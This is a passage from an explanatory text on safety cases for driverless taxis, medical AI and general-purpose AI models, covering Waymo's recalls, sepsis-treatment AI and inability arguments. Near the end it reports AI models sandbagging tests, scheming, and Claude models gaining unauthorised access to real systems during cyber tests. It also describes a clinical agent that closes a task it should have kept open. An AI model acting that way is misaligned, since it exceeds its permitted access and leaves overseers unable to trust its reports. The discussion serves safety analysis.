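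## Release decisions and keeping the case up to date

Once the company has dealt with the faults its reviewers found, somebody has to decide whether release 1 may carry the public. Besides approving or rejecting the release outright, the company can approve it for fewer cars, fewer miles or better weather than its engineers wanted.

### Three tiers at Waymo

Suppose Waymo has new software for driving in denser fog. Favarò and colleagues describe three groups of staff who would handle it.

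Each of Waymo's test methods has an owner, an expert who oversees the method and knows its weaknesses. Before the evaluation begins, the owners propose targets for the release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews these proposals, and a safety board approves or changes them. When the software is ready, each owner writes a report on how it performed and presents it in person. The committee considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The board then makes the release decision and is accountable for it.

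Under this system, the people who run a test do not decide whether its results are good enough. Senior leaders can also question the experts directly, so they are less likely to miss a bad result that a summary left out. However, everyone in the three tiers works for Waymo, and the board approves both the targets and the release, so it could approve targets that are easy to meet.

The taxi company is too small to need three committees, but it can still separate the same roles. Its test engineers report their findings, a small group makes a recommendation, and a director who is not responsible for meeting the launch date makes the final decision.

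### Conditions of approval

Waymo's board also decides how a release goes into service. It can narrow the operational design domain, for example by excluding the densest fog. It can introduce the software to the fleet gradually, following a plan written in advance, with extra monitoring at first. It can also cap the fleet's total miles and divide them unevenly between cities, because a release approved for rain will encounter heavier rain in some than in others.

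The taxi company approves release 1 for a first phase of 20 taxis over about six months, capped at 500,000 miles. At the human rate of 0.2 pedestrian injuries per million miles, the company would expect 0.1 injuries over that distance. A first phase without pedestrian injuries would therefore prove little about the taxis' safety, as the table shows.

| True rate of pedestrian injuries per million miles | Expected injuries in the first phase | Chance of no injuries |
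|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 (the company's target) | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.2 (human drivers) | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.8 (four times the human rate) | 0.4 | 67% |

Even a fleet four times as dangerous as human drivers would probably finish the phase without injuring a pedestrian. A single injury would not prove the fleet was dangerous either, since a fleet that met the target would have a 5% chance of causing at least one. The company would learn more from how the injury happened than from the injury rate.

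The cap still protects people. At four times the human rate, the full service would injure about four pedestrians a year, while the first phase would injure 0.4 on average. The company could therefore find the problem while few people are exposed to it, provided it monitors events more common than injuries.

### Early-warning indicators

It does this with safety performance indicators, each tied to a claim in the safety case. For the first phase, it chooses six.

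| Claim | What the company measures | What it expects | What it does if the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| People step out from behind parked vehicles about 80 times per million miles | Number of these situations | About 40 | At 60 or more, it adds no cars until it has recalculated the injury rate |
| The taxis slow to 20 miles an hour beside vehicles that hide the pavement | Share of such vehicles passed at a higher speed | At most 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 200 on any day, it suspends the release |
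| The software registers a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds | Time from when the person comes into view | No slower cases | Engineers review any slower case the same day |
| The simulator predicts what happens when someone steps out | How close the taxi comes to the person, on the road and in simulation | Similar distances | Engineers correct the simulator and repeat the 4,800 runs |
| Remote staff answer requests promptly | Waiting time | 99% of answers within 10 seconds | It reduces the number of cars in service |
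| A taxi stays still after a collision until staff know where everyone is | Movements before staff give permission | None | It takes the whole fleet off the road |

The speed indicator gives the fastest warning. If each taxi passes two such vehicles per mile, the 20 taxis together pass about 5,500 a day and are expected to pass five or six of them too fast. A software fault that raised the share to 1 in 100 would produce about 55 cases on the first day, while injury counts might not reveal the fault for years.

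The count of people stepping out takes longer but is still useful within the phase. If the true rate were 80 per million miles, the company would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing 60 or more cases in 500,000 miles, so a count that high would be strong evidence that the claim was wrong.

These indicators can reveal problems only with claims that are written down. The taxis might slow perfectly beside every van and still hit people in a situation the safety case doesn't cover, so staff also need to check the near-miss reports for new situations.

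### What makes a safety case "living"

Engineers call a safety case "living" when they revise it as the system, its surroundings or their knowledge changes. Waymo's version is its safety determination lifecycle, in which Favarò and colleagues view safety in three ways. During development, safety emerges gradually from careful engineering. At a readiness review, it is a prediction about one configuration in one deployment. After launch, staff compare the prediction with what happens on the road.

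The last stage is called "continuous confidence growth". The name is too optimistic, because road data can also reduce confidence. High confidence in lagging indicators, such as injury counts, is expected to take years.

A company can review its case before a planned change, such as new software or a new city, as Waymo does with its readiness review. A change to the operating conditions can also require new documents. California's motor vehicle department approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo in November 2025. Waymo then asked the state's utilities commission, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve an updated passenger safety plan dated January 2026.

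Other triggers come without warning, such as an incident or an assumption that stops being true. If the taxi company's case assumes that the city has no trams, somebody must be responsible for finding out when the council plans to build a line, because otherwise the company may not learn about it until there is a collision.

The company also needs version control for its safety case. Each claim lists the software release it covers, its supporting evidence and the claims that depend on it. When engineers change the pedestrian detector for release 2, they can see which evidence they need to replace.

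| Evidence from release 1 | Whether it counts for release 2 |
|---|---|
| Crash records used to set the limit of 0.1 | Yes, because they describe human drivers |
| Log of people stepping out from behind vehicles | Mostly, unless the taxis start using different streets or hours |
| Detector tests on unseen images | No, because the detector is new |
| 60 track runs | No, because the taxi may now start braking later |
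| 4,800 simulated situations | No, for the same reason |
| Miles driven without injuring a pedestrian | Partly, depending on how much the driving has changed |

The last row is the hardest to judge. Suppose release 1 drove 5 million miles, release 2 has driven 200,000, and neither has injured a pedestrian. If all the miles count, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is about 0.6 per million miles. If only release 2's miles count, it is 15 per million. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo uses data from earlier releases if they are still relevant to how the car behaves, and that how much it relies on them can depend on how much has changed. This is a sensible rule, but it requires engineers to know which behaviour a change will affect, which can be hard, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows.

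### The school-bus violations

US drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, these features made some cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus drive on, because the software treated them as being in the bus's way. This happened only after the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.

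A change to one part of the software had therefore undermined evidence about another part. Even if earlier releases had behaved well around school buses, that was no longer evidence that the new release would.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the first known violation |
|---|---|---:|
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drives on | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
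| 30 October | Waymo's field safety committee approves a software fix outside the normal release schedule | 38 |
| 5 November | Waymo begins to install the fix | 44 |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall of 3,067 vehicles | 71 |

Waymo found the first violation through its own monitoring, and its engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. Media reports prompted the federal investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

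Waymo has not published what its safety case claims about school buses, but the violations contradicted any claim that its cars reliably obeyed this traffic law. None of the violations led to a collision, so they would not have appeared in an injury rate. The board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. That comparison helps to show how large the risk is, but the cars would still be breaking the law even if they did so less often than people.

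Waymo's recall report describes a software change and mentions no suspension of service. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. On 24 November, Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had stopped driving at those hours or planned to. Suspending service at those hours would have protected children while engineers worked on the fix, though Waymo would have had to give up some trips.

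Austin school officials reported at least three more violations after 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025). Another violation, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), explains that an empty Waymo car stopped correctly and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

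This violation contradicted a different kind of claim, the operational claim that remote staff give correct answers. Waymo's cars could have broken the law on a human's advice even if their software recognised perfectly when to stop.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports the agency's statement that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. This contradicts any claim that the fix had solved the problem, but it does not show that the fix did nothing. The cars had by then driven for almost a year with the fix, compared with about two months with the fault, so the total number of incidents could be higher after the fix even if the rate had fallen.

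### The freeway closures

Beginning in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into planned construction zones on six occasions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that the field safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it handled closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. On 8 June the safety board decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

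The spring events contradicted the claim that the cars recognise closed lanes and stay out of them. The autumn events also contradicted the claim that Waymo had fixed the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Three more incidents in closed lanes followed on 9 November.

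California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's motor vehicle department said earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering closed lanes, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In May, Waymo had restricted freeway driving within a day of the incident in the Bay Area. In November, its cars were still entering closed lanes four days after the incident near Burlingame, and the company stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets only after the ban.

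Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported two recalls on 20 November. Rivers says they seem to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to, and Waymo had already fixed the software responsible. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo's only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

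Narrowing the operational design domain in this way is often the fastest protection available. Waymo responded similarly to a problem with flooded roads earlier in the year, tightening its weather limits and updating its maps by 20 April while it was still developing a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA.

Waymo says the incidents in closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries, and cites its low crash rates. Those rates are good evidence about city streets, but the human benchmark they are compared with excludes freeways. The rates are also weak evidence about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, such as a car driving at speed towards road workers.

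In the school-bus and freeway faults, as in the Cruise crash, the car followed one reasonable rule when another should have taken priority. The rules it followed were to make way for a bus, avoid a hazard and clear the road after a collision. Testing each rule separately might not have revealed the problem. The taxi company therefore adds claims about which rule takes priority and tests its rules in pairs. Ten rules make 45 pairs, which is few enough to simulate.

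The company also decides in advance what evidence it will need to lift a restriction. California wants Waymo to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but has given no timetable. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter at most one in every 1,000 closed lanes they encounter, a company needs about 3,000 varied encounters without a mistake. It can collect some of these in simulation and others with a specialist behind the wheel, as Waymo still does in its freeway tests.

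## Safety cases for medical AI

Hospitals had safety cases years before driverless taxis did. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) introduced its safety standards for health software in 2009, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps since 2014. Developers of medical AI can start from these rules, but most of the experience behind them comes from simpler machines.

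### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug or other fluid into a patient at a controlled rate. The FDA had received many reports of software errors, failed alarms and wrong doses, and believed that better design could have prevented many of the resulting injuries. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) therefore recommends that manufacturers include a safety case when they apply to sell a pump. The application has to show that the new pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

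The safety case for a drug pump should cover four main hazards: the wrong drug, contamination, a delivery error such as the wrong dose, and physical injury such as a burn. The manufacturer traces each hazard to its causes and shows that every dangerous situation has at least one safety control that works in the finished pump. The FDA also wants a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, and its reviewers compare the manufacturer's arguments with data from pumps in use. Two of the FDA's sample hazards apply equally to AI: users ignore warnings that appear too often, and they work around dose limits that don't suit the patient.

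The guidance was still in force in 2026, but it is not binding. A manufacturer can take another approach that complies with the underlying law.

It is also much easier to make a safety case for a pump than for an AI system. A nurse chooses the dose, and engineers can specify exactly what the pump should do next. Habli, Lawton and Porter observe in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) that regulators and manufacturers have kept critical medical software predictable by defining its functions tightly. Nobody can define the right treatment for a very sick patient as tightly.

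### The NHS standards

England has two standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety case and a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients. A clinical safety officer reviews the manufacturer's documents, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*.

The manufacturer and the hospital should find different hazards. For an AI that reads chest scans, the manufacturer might log that the AI misses small tumours, while the hospital might log that its warnings go to an inbox nobody reads at weekends.

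According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the law only requires health bodies to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018, though NHS web pages often describe them as compulsory. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow for standards that health bodies and software suppliers must obey, and future revisions will probably use these powers.

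Those revisions are under way. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them wanted to keep mandatory requirements. They also identified AI as a gap in the standards and thought compliance checks were too weak. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*.

### Four dangerous decisions about sepsis

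The AI Clinician is a research system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Every four hours it recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from hospital records, with a reward when a patient survived for 90 days.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed the AI Clinician, a system that recommends sepsis treatment, using AMLAS, the University of York's safety-assurance method for machine-learned components. They defined four hazardous decisions from expert opinion and earlier research, then looked for them at 984,269 points in intensive-care records where a clinician had chosen a treatment.

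| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | How often clinicians made this decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor for a patient with very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid for a patient with very low blood pressure who probably needs it | 661 | 54% |
| The maximum dose of fluid for a patient who probably has too much already | 9,409 | 37% |

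The AI made the first, second and fourth decisions less often than clinicians did, but the difference for the third was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the AI to penalize all four decisions. Clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original AI recommended 20,079, and the retrained AI recommended 18,929, which was 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

This is useful evidence for a narrow claim, but the retrained AI still recommended a hazardous decision almost 19,000 times. A penalty only discourages such decisions, whereas a separate rule could block them or require a doctor to confirm them. The counts also come from the data used for training, so they do not show what the AI would recommend for patients at another hospital.

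The definitions of the hazards may be partly wrong. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and Festor and colleagues suggest that they may have done so deliberately. If the clinicians were right to do so, the researchers penalised the AI for some good decisions and may have taught it to overtreat healthier patients.

### Eleven versions and an alarm

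Companies want to retrain medical AI as they collect more data, but a regulator that has approved one version cannot assume the next is as good. In the US, a company can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how it will assess their effects. Updates that stay within the plan need no new application. The FDA issued its main guidance on these plans in August 2025.

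The company thus agrees on its acceptance criteria before it knows how an update performs, as the taxi company does with its pedestrian target. But Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that the US and European rules do not specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an older version. Their system, also called AEGIS, makes these decisions automatically.

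Researchers tested AEGIS on a model for detecting sepsis, using the records of 20,336 patients from one hospital and some additional data. They set aside 4,067 of those patients as a fixed test set, then assessed the first version of the model and ten updates. AEGIS rejects an update that catches fewer than 65% of sepsis cases in the fixed test set. It sends an update to clinicians for review if the share of cases caught is more than 1.5 percentage points below the first version's 72.3%. If the new patients' data look moderately different from earlier data, AEGIS approves the update only with extra monitoring.

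AEGIS also checks the model already in use against each new batch of patients. It raises an alarm if that model performs badly or if more than 90% of the measurements it relies on have changed significantly.

| Version | New data | Sepsis cases caught in the fixed test | Decision on the new version | Alarm for the version in use |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| First version and updates 1–5 | Ordinary records from the same hospital | 72–75% | Approve | No |
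| Update 6 | Records from another hospital | 81% | Approve with extra monitoring | No |
| Update 7 | Clean records, but training data mixed with another hospital's | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| Update 8 | 100 severely distorted records | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| Update 9 | Clean records | 82% | Approve | No |
| Update 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 43% | Reject | Yes |

At update 8, the alarm sounded for the model in use while its replacement passed. This could happen because AEGIS tested the two models on different patients. The replacement was trained on about 21,000 records, so 100 distorted ones barely affected it, and AEGIS tested it on the fixed test set, which contained no distorted records. AEGIS tested the model in use on the distorted batch, and it did badly.

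It makes sense to ask separately whether a new model is fit for release and whether the current one is still safe, because a hospital that checked only the new model would have missed the problem. However, the test by Afdideh and colleagues does not support their further claim that the alarm strengthens the case for releasing the replacement, because nobody had shown that the replacement would handle the distorted records any better. If a laboratory had switched its units of measurement without telling anyone, for example, both models might fail, and the hospital would need to fix the data.

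Update 8 also did worse on the fixed test than update 7, which AEGIS had sent for review. It passed without review by clinicians only because AEGIS deferred the comparison with the first version while the alarm was sounding. A company that writes such an exception into its change plan should have to justify it to the regulator, since it relaxes a check when something has gone wrong.

A second trial, on software that outlines brain tumours in scans, shows how small allowances can add up. AEGIS compared each update with the last one it had approved and rejected updates 8 to 12 because they were worse than update 7. It would have approved all five if it had allowed each update to score up to 0.02 lower than the last approved one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score would then have fallen from 0.742 to 0.698, a drop of more than twice the allowance. A fixed minimum score prevents this if the company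 sets it high enough.

These trials show how the decision rules work but don't measure how well they would protect patients. The researchers designed updates 6 to 10 of the sepsis model to produce particular decisions. The model also used data from each patient's entire intensive care stay, including its length, so it could not have warned a doctor in time.

### Proposals from 2026

On 9 March 2026, Daniel Chu, chief product officer of the genetics company 23andMe and a former Waymo employee, spoke at a National Academies workshop on AI in cancer care. His slides, *Lessons From the Integration of AI Across Other Industries* (Chu, 2026), recommend a formal safety case like Waymo's as a middle way between endless delay and reckless expansion. For cancer AI, such a safety case could include a hazard analysis, acceptance criteria, tests on representative patients, incident reports and a way to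 return to an earlier version.

Chu advises copying Waymo's decision to start in Phoenix, where the weather is steady and the streets are simple. A cancer AI could start with common screening, such as for breast or lung cancer, and refer rare cases to clinicians. Chu also warns against judging an AI by how often clinicians override it, since that rate may fall because the AI has improved or because clinicians have stopped checking. Chu would instead use the model's own uncertainty to select cases for review, but a model can report low uncertainty about a rare tumour and still be wrong.

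*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) is about AI agents that manage a patient's care over weeks or months. In its example, a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, is travelling when a test is due. The agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be reasonable, but closing the task can remove the only reminder that the patient still needs a test.

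They therefore propose a "trajectory safety case", which covers the whole course of care as well as individual decisions. Its claims fall into four areas.

| Claim area | What the case must show | How it could apply to the warfarin patient |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation and control | What the agent may do, and when it loses permission | The agent may rebook a test but cannot postpone it again close to the deadline |
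| Trajectory records and obligations | What the agent has done, which tasks remain and who is responsible for them | The test stays on the list until someone has reviewed a result |
| Supervision, degradation and rescue | Who takes over, how quickly, and what keeps running meanwhile | A clinic takes charge of the patient while reminders continue |
| Continuing evidence | Whether the arrangements still work as models, patients and staff change | The hospital interrupts the agent at random and times how long a clinician needs to take over |

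Developers would supply evidence about the model, but the hospital would be responsible for the safety case, because only the hospital knows whether a clinician will be free to take over from the agent. Finishing tasks is not enough. In one benchmark that Liu and Liu cite, agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored only 32% to 88% on the quality of their decisions about how urgently patients needed care. The proposal is untested, and a hospital that followed it would need enough staff to answer the agent's requests.

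On 10 September, a British national commission on the regulation of medical AI recommended a staged rollout of new tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the medicines regulator (MLex, *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026). The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October (Bone, *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*, 2026). Staged release and monitoring are parts of a good safety case, but a regulator can require them without asking anyone to explain why the tool is safe.

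A rival idea, published in the medical journal JAMA in May 2026, is to license clinical AI. US lawmakers had already considered treating AI as a kind of practitioner, in a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2025 that would make AI systems eligible to prescribe drugs (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026, *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*).

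Licensing medical AI is attractive if it works as it does for doctors. New doctors pass examinations, work under supervision and may practise only within certain limits, but nobody writes a safety case for them. The same approach could suit an AI whose work is too varied for a complete list of hazards, and a licensing board could suspend a system that performed badly.

But examinations are better evidence about people than about AI. A doctor who can treat one patient with pneumonia can usually treat the next, while an AI that works well at one hospital may fail at another that formats its records differently. A company can also replace its model overnight, and a single fault in the model could affect every hospital that uses it. A licensing board would need rules for updates, as well as evidence about how each hospital sets up and uses the AI, so it could reasonably require a safety case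 as a condition of the licence.

### Where medicine differs from driving

The taxi company's top-level goal covers only risk, but the goal for medical AI also has to include benefit, because even a good treatment harms some patients. Suppose an AI and a group of radiologists each examine scans from the same 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer.

| | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers found | 48 | 54 |
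| Cancers missed | 12 | 6 |
| Healthy women called back for more tests | 400 | 700 |

The AI halves the number of missed cancers but calls back 300 more healthy women, or 50 for each extra cancer it finds. Some of these women will have an unnecessary biopsy. Whether the AI is better depends on how much harm the extra tests do and how much patients gain from earlier treatment. The safety case has to state how many extra callbacks are acceptable for each extra cancer found, or the engineers and doctors may each assume a different number.

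Limits on use transfer better to medicine. A hospital can restrict an AI to adults or to one type of scanner, much as the taxi company restricts its cars to certain streets and weather. But a change in the patients may be harder to see than snow. When Afdideh and colleagues compared two real hospitals, AEGIS reliably detected the difference in batches of 500 patients but in only 11% of batches of 200. A hospital with 50 suitable patients a month would need ten months to reach 500. Patients outside the limits still need care, so the restriction is safe only if a clinician is available to treat them.

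Harm is also harder to see in medicine. People notice a car crash immediately, but a missed tumour may not be found until the next screening two years later. A company that updates its model every three months will have released eight new versions by then. When a patient with sepsis dies, it is often impossible to tell whether different advice would have saved them. Afdideh and colleagues note that the FDA's database of adverse events misses a gradual decline in performance, because no single event has to be reported. Liu and Liu suggest monitoring a similar group of patients whose care is managed by people. Comparing the AI with its own past results would miss a fault present since launch.

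Doctors are also a less certain benchmark than drivers. Everyone agrees that a crash is bad, but doctors disagree about how much fluid a sepsis patient should receive. They also know things that the records omit. Habli and colleagues describe a patient who has lost fluid in ways that nobody can record electronically. An AI might recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged. An AI that always agreed with doctors would repeat their mistakes, and one that disagreed might be better or worse than they are. But researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without the AI and compare the results, which would be much harder to do with pedestrians.

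The biggest difference is who controls the system. Waymo runs its whole fleet, but a medical AI company sells its product to hospitals with their own staff, computers and habits. A clinician usually makes the final decision. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma for the clinician, because the AI is nearly useless if the clinician works out the answer independently, but accepting its advice blindly removes the human check. They conclude that nobody can show the AI is safe by assessing it alone, because the clinician is part of the system.

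The clinician may also pay less attention as the AI improves, as Chu warns. Suppose an AI gives harmful advice in 2% of cases and clinicians catch 80% of it, so harmful advice gets through in 0.4% of cases. The company then halves the error rate to 1%, but clinicians have come to trust the AI and catch only half of its mistakes. Harmful advice now gets through in 0.5% of cases, so patients are worse off although the AI is better. Waymo dealt with this problem by no longer relying on a person to watch the road. A hospital that keeps the clinician in charge needs evidence that clinicians still catch mistakes, for example from exercises with deliberately wrong advice. It must repeat these exercises after launch, because clinicians' behaviour will change even if the software stays the same.

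### An AI that renews prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Politico reported at the time that the AI could renew about 190 common drugs, but not pain medications, ADHD medications or injectables. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the AI would work without doctors.

The safety case for a service of this kind could have the following goal:

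> Release 1 of the renewal service poses no unreasonable risk to adults in the state who ask to renew a listed drug at their current dose, and its benefits to them outweigh the remaining risks.

Six claims could support it.

| No. | Claim | Evidence |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | The AI renews only listed drugs, at the same dose, for patients within the limits | Automatic checks on every renewal |
| 2 | It recognises reasons not to renew, such as pregnancy or another drug that interacts badly | Tests on difficult cases that the developers have not seen |
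| 3 | The information it relies on is correct | Comparison of patients' answers with medical and pharmacy records |
| 4 | Patients it turns away reach a clinician before their medicine runs out | Waiting times, including at weekends and on holidays |
| 5 | Somebody is responsible for every test or check-up that falls due | A list of open tasks, each with a named owner |
| 6 | The benefit of fewer missed doses outweighs the harm from wrong renewals | Health records of users and of similar patients who see a doctor |

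The 250 reviews provide limited evidence for Claim 2. If one request in 50 should be refused, doctors would see only about five such requests among the first 250 in a class. An AI that wrongly approved a fifth of such requests would have about a 37% chance of getting through all 250 without a mistake. To show with 95% confidence that the AI wrongly approves no more than one in 100, the company needs to test it on about 300 varied requests that should be refused, without it approving any. Finding that many in ordinary use would take about 15,000 requests, but the company can put them all into a test before launch.

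Doctronic had also compared its AI with doctors on 500 urgent-care cases and reported that their treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time, but renewing prescriptions is a different task. A patient in urgent care has a new complaint, while a patient renewing a prescription may feel well and not know about the problem that makes the drug dangerous. Because one serious mistake could matter more than 496 matches, the company would also have to explain the four cases in which the plans differed.

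A cautious AI could satisfy claim 2 by refusing whenever it was unsure, but refusals can hurt people. Someone who suddenly stops taking an epilepsy drug may have a seizure. The company therefore has to set targets for claims 2 and 4 together and measure what happens to the patients the AI turns away.

Claim 5 is easy to overlook because it concerns something the AI does not do. Some drugs for high blood pressure require regular kidney function tests, and a doctor may order the test when the patient comes in for a renewal. If the AI replaces the visit, the test may not get ordered. Every renewal could match what a doctor would have decided from the same information, while nobody notices that the patient's kidneys are failing. The service could refuse to renew such a drug without a recent result, but then it must help the patient get tested before the tablets run out.

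The company could begin with drugs for which neither a wrong renewal nor a missed week of doses would do much harm. Before adding a drug that requires blood tests, it would have to show that patients were getting the tests.

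## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write essays, fix software and answer questions on almost any subject. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, but several parts of a safety case are much harder to write for a system with no fixed use.

### What changes without a fixed use

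An AI developer can limit who uses a general-purpose model, which tools it operates and which requests it refuses, but these limits leave an enormous range of uses. A customer can connect the model to an email account or a payment system after the developer has finished testing, and the safety case then no longer describes the system in use. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

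Developers also have no human accident rate to compare their models with. The taxi company could take its benchmark of 0.2 pedestrian injuries per million miles from police records, but the harms that worry AI developers most, such as an engineered epidemic, have rarely or never happened. Developers therefore often base their criteria on what a model can do. Google DeepMind tests its models against "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

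Ordinary testing reveals little about very rare harms. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day and gives no dangerous answer in 10,000 test conversations. The rule used for the taxis puts the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers at 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 30,000 a day. A million test conversations without a dangerous answer would lower this to 300 a day. Both figures assume that real conversations resemble the tests, but people who want dangerous answers will keep rewording their requests until one works.

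### The inability argument

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by showing that the model is not capable of causing the harm. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, calls this an inability argument. The paper's other three arguments are that safeguards would contain a capable model, that the model would behave well even without them, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the simplest of the four to defend, because the developer does not need to know how the model is inclined to behave or how well the safeguards work.

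In 2024, researchers including staff of Britain's AI Security Institute published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, using the Claims, Arguments, Evidence format. The examples below are invented.

| Step | What the developer supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the model adds no unacceptable cyber risk in a given deployment | Release 1 of the chatbot does not let untrained people carry out serious attacks |
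| Risk models | Accounts of who could cause what harm, and how the model might help | Someone with no technical training shuts down a hospital's computers |
| Proxy tasks | Safe exercises that stand in for the difficult steps | 60 exercises on practice computers |
| Threshold | The result at which the claim fails | The model completes more than 10% of the exercises |
| Evidence | Test results, and details of the tools and time the model had | The model completes two of the 60, or 3% |

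The argument holds only if the exercises are no harder than the real steps and the testers brought out the model's full ability. Someone else might succeed with better tools or more attempts. The model could also deliberately do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer has to rule out all of these before a score of 3% is good evidence that the model can't carry out the real steps.

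Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't argue why that evidence is enough. The claim is also too strong, since no set of exercises could establish that there is *no* risk.

The template made most sense when models failed such exercises by a wide margin, because even a rough test could then settle the question. That margin has since shrunk or disappeared. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cyber tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the incidents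 do not show that the released versions were unsafe, but Anthropic could hardly argue that these models were unable to break into a computer.

Tests can also become too easy to be informative. Anthropic's models now score at or near the maximum on the company's best task-based tests of whether they can automate AI research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name. Once a model passes nearly every task, its score no longer shows how far it is below or above a dangerous level.

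The developer then has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, which requires continuing evidence that they work. The same blogger notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers meant to block help with known types of chemical and biological weapon. A model that relied on those classifiers may not have been safe during those months, while a model unable to help with such weapons would have been safe without them.

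### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developers' intentions. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when used inside the company. The argument has two halves:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
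2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on proxy tasks.

If the first half is right, it is enough for the model to lack one of the two abilities, so the case could still hold if the model was good at the other.

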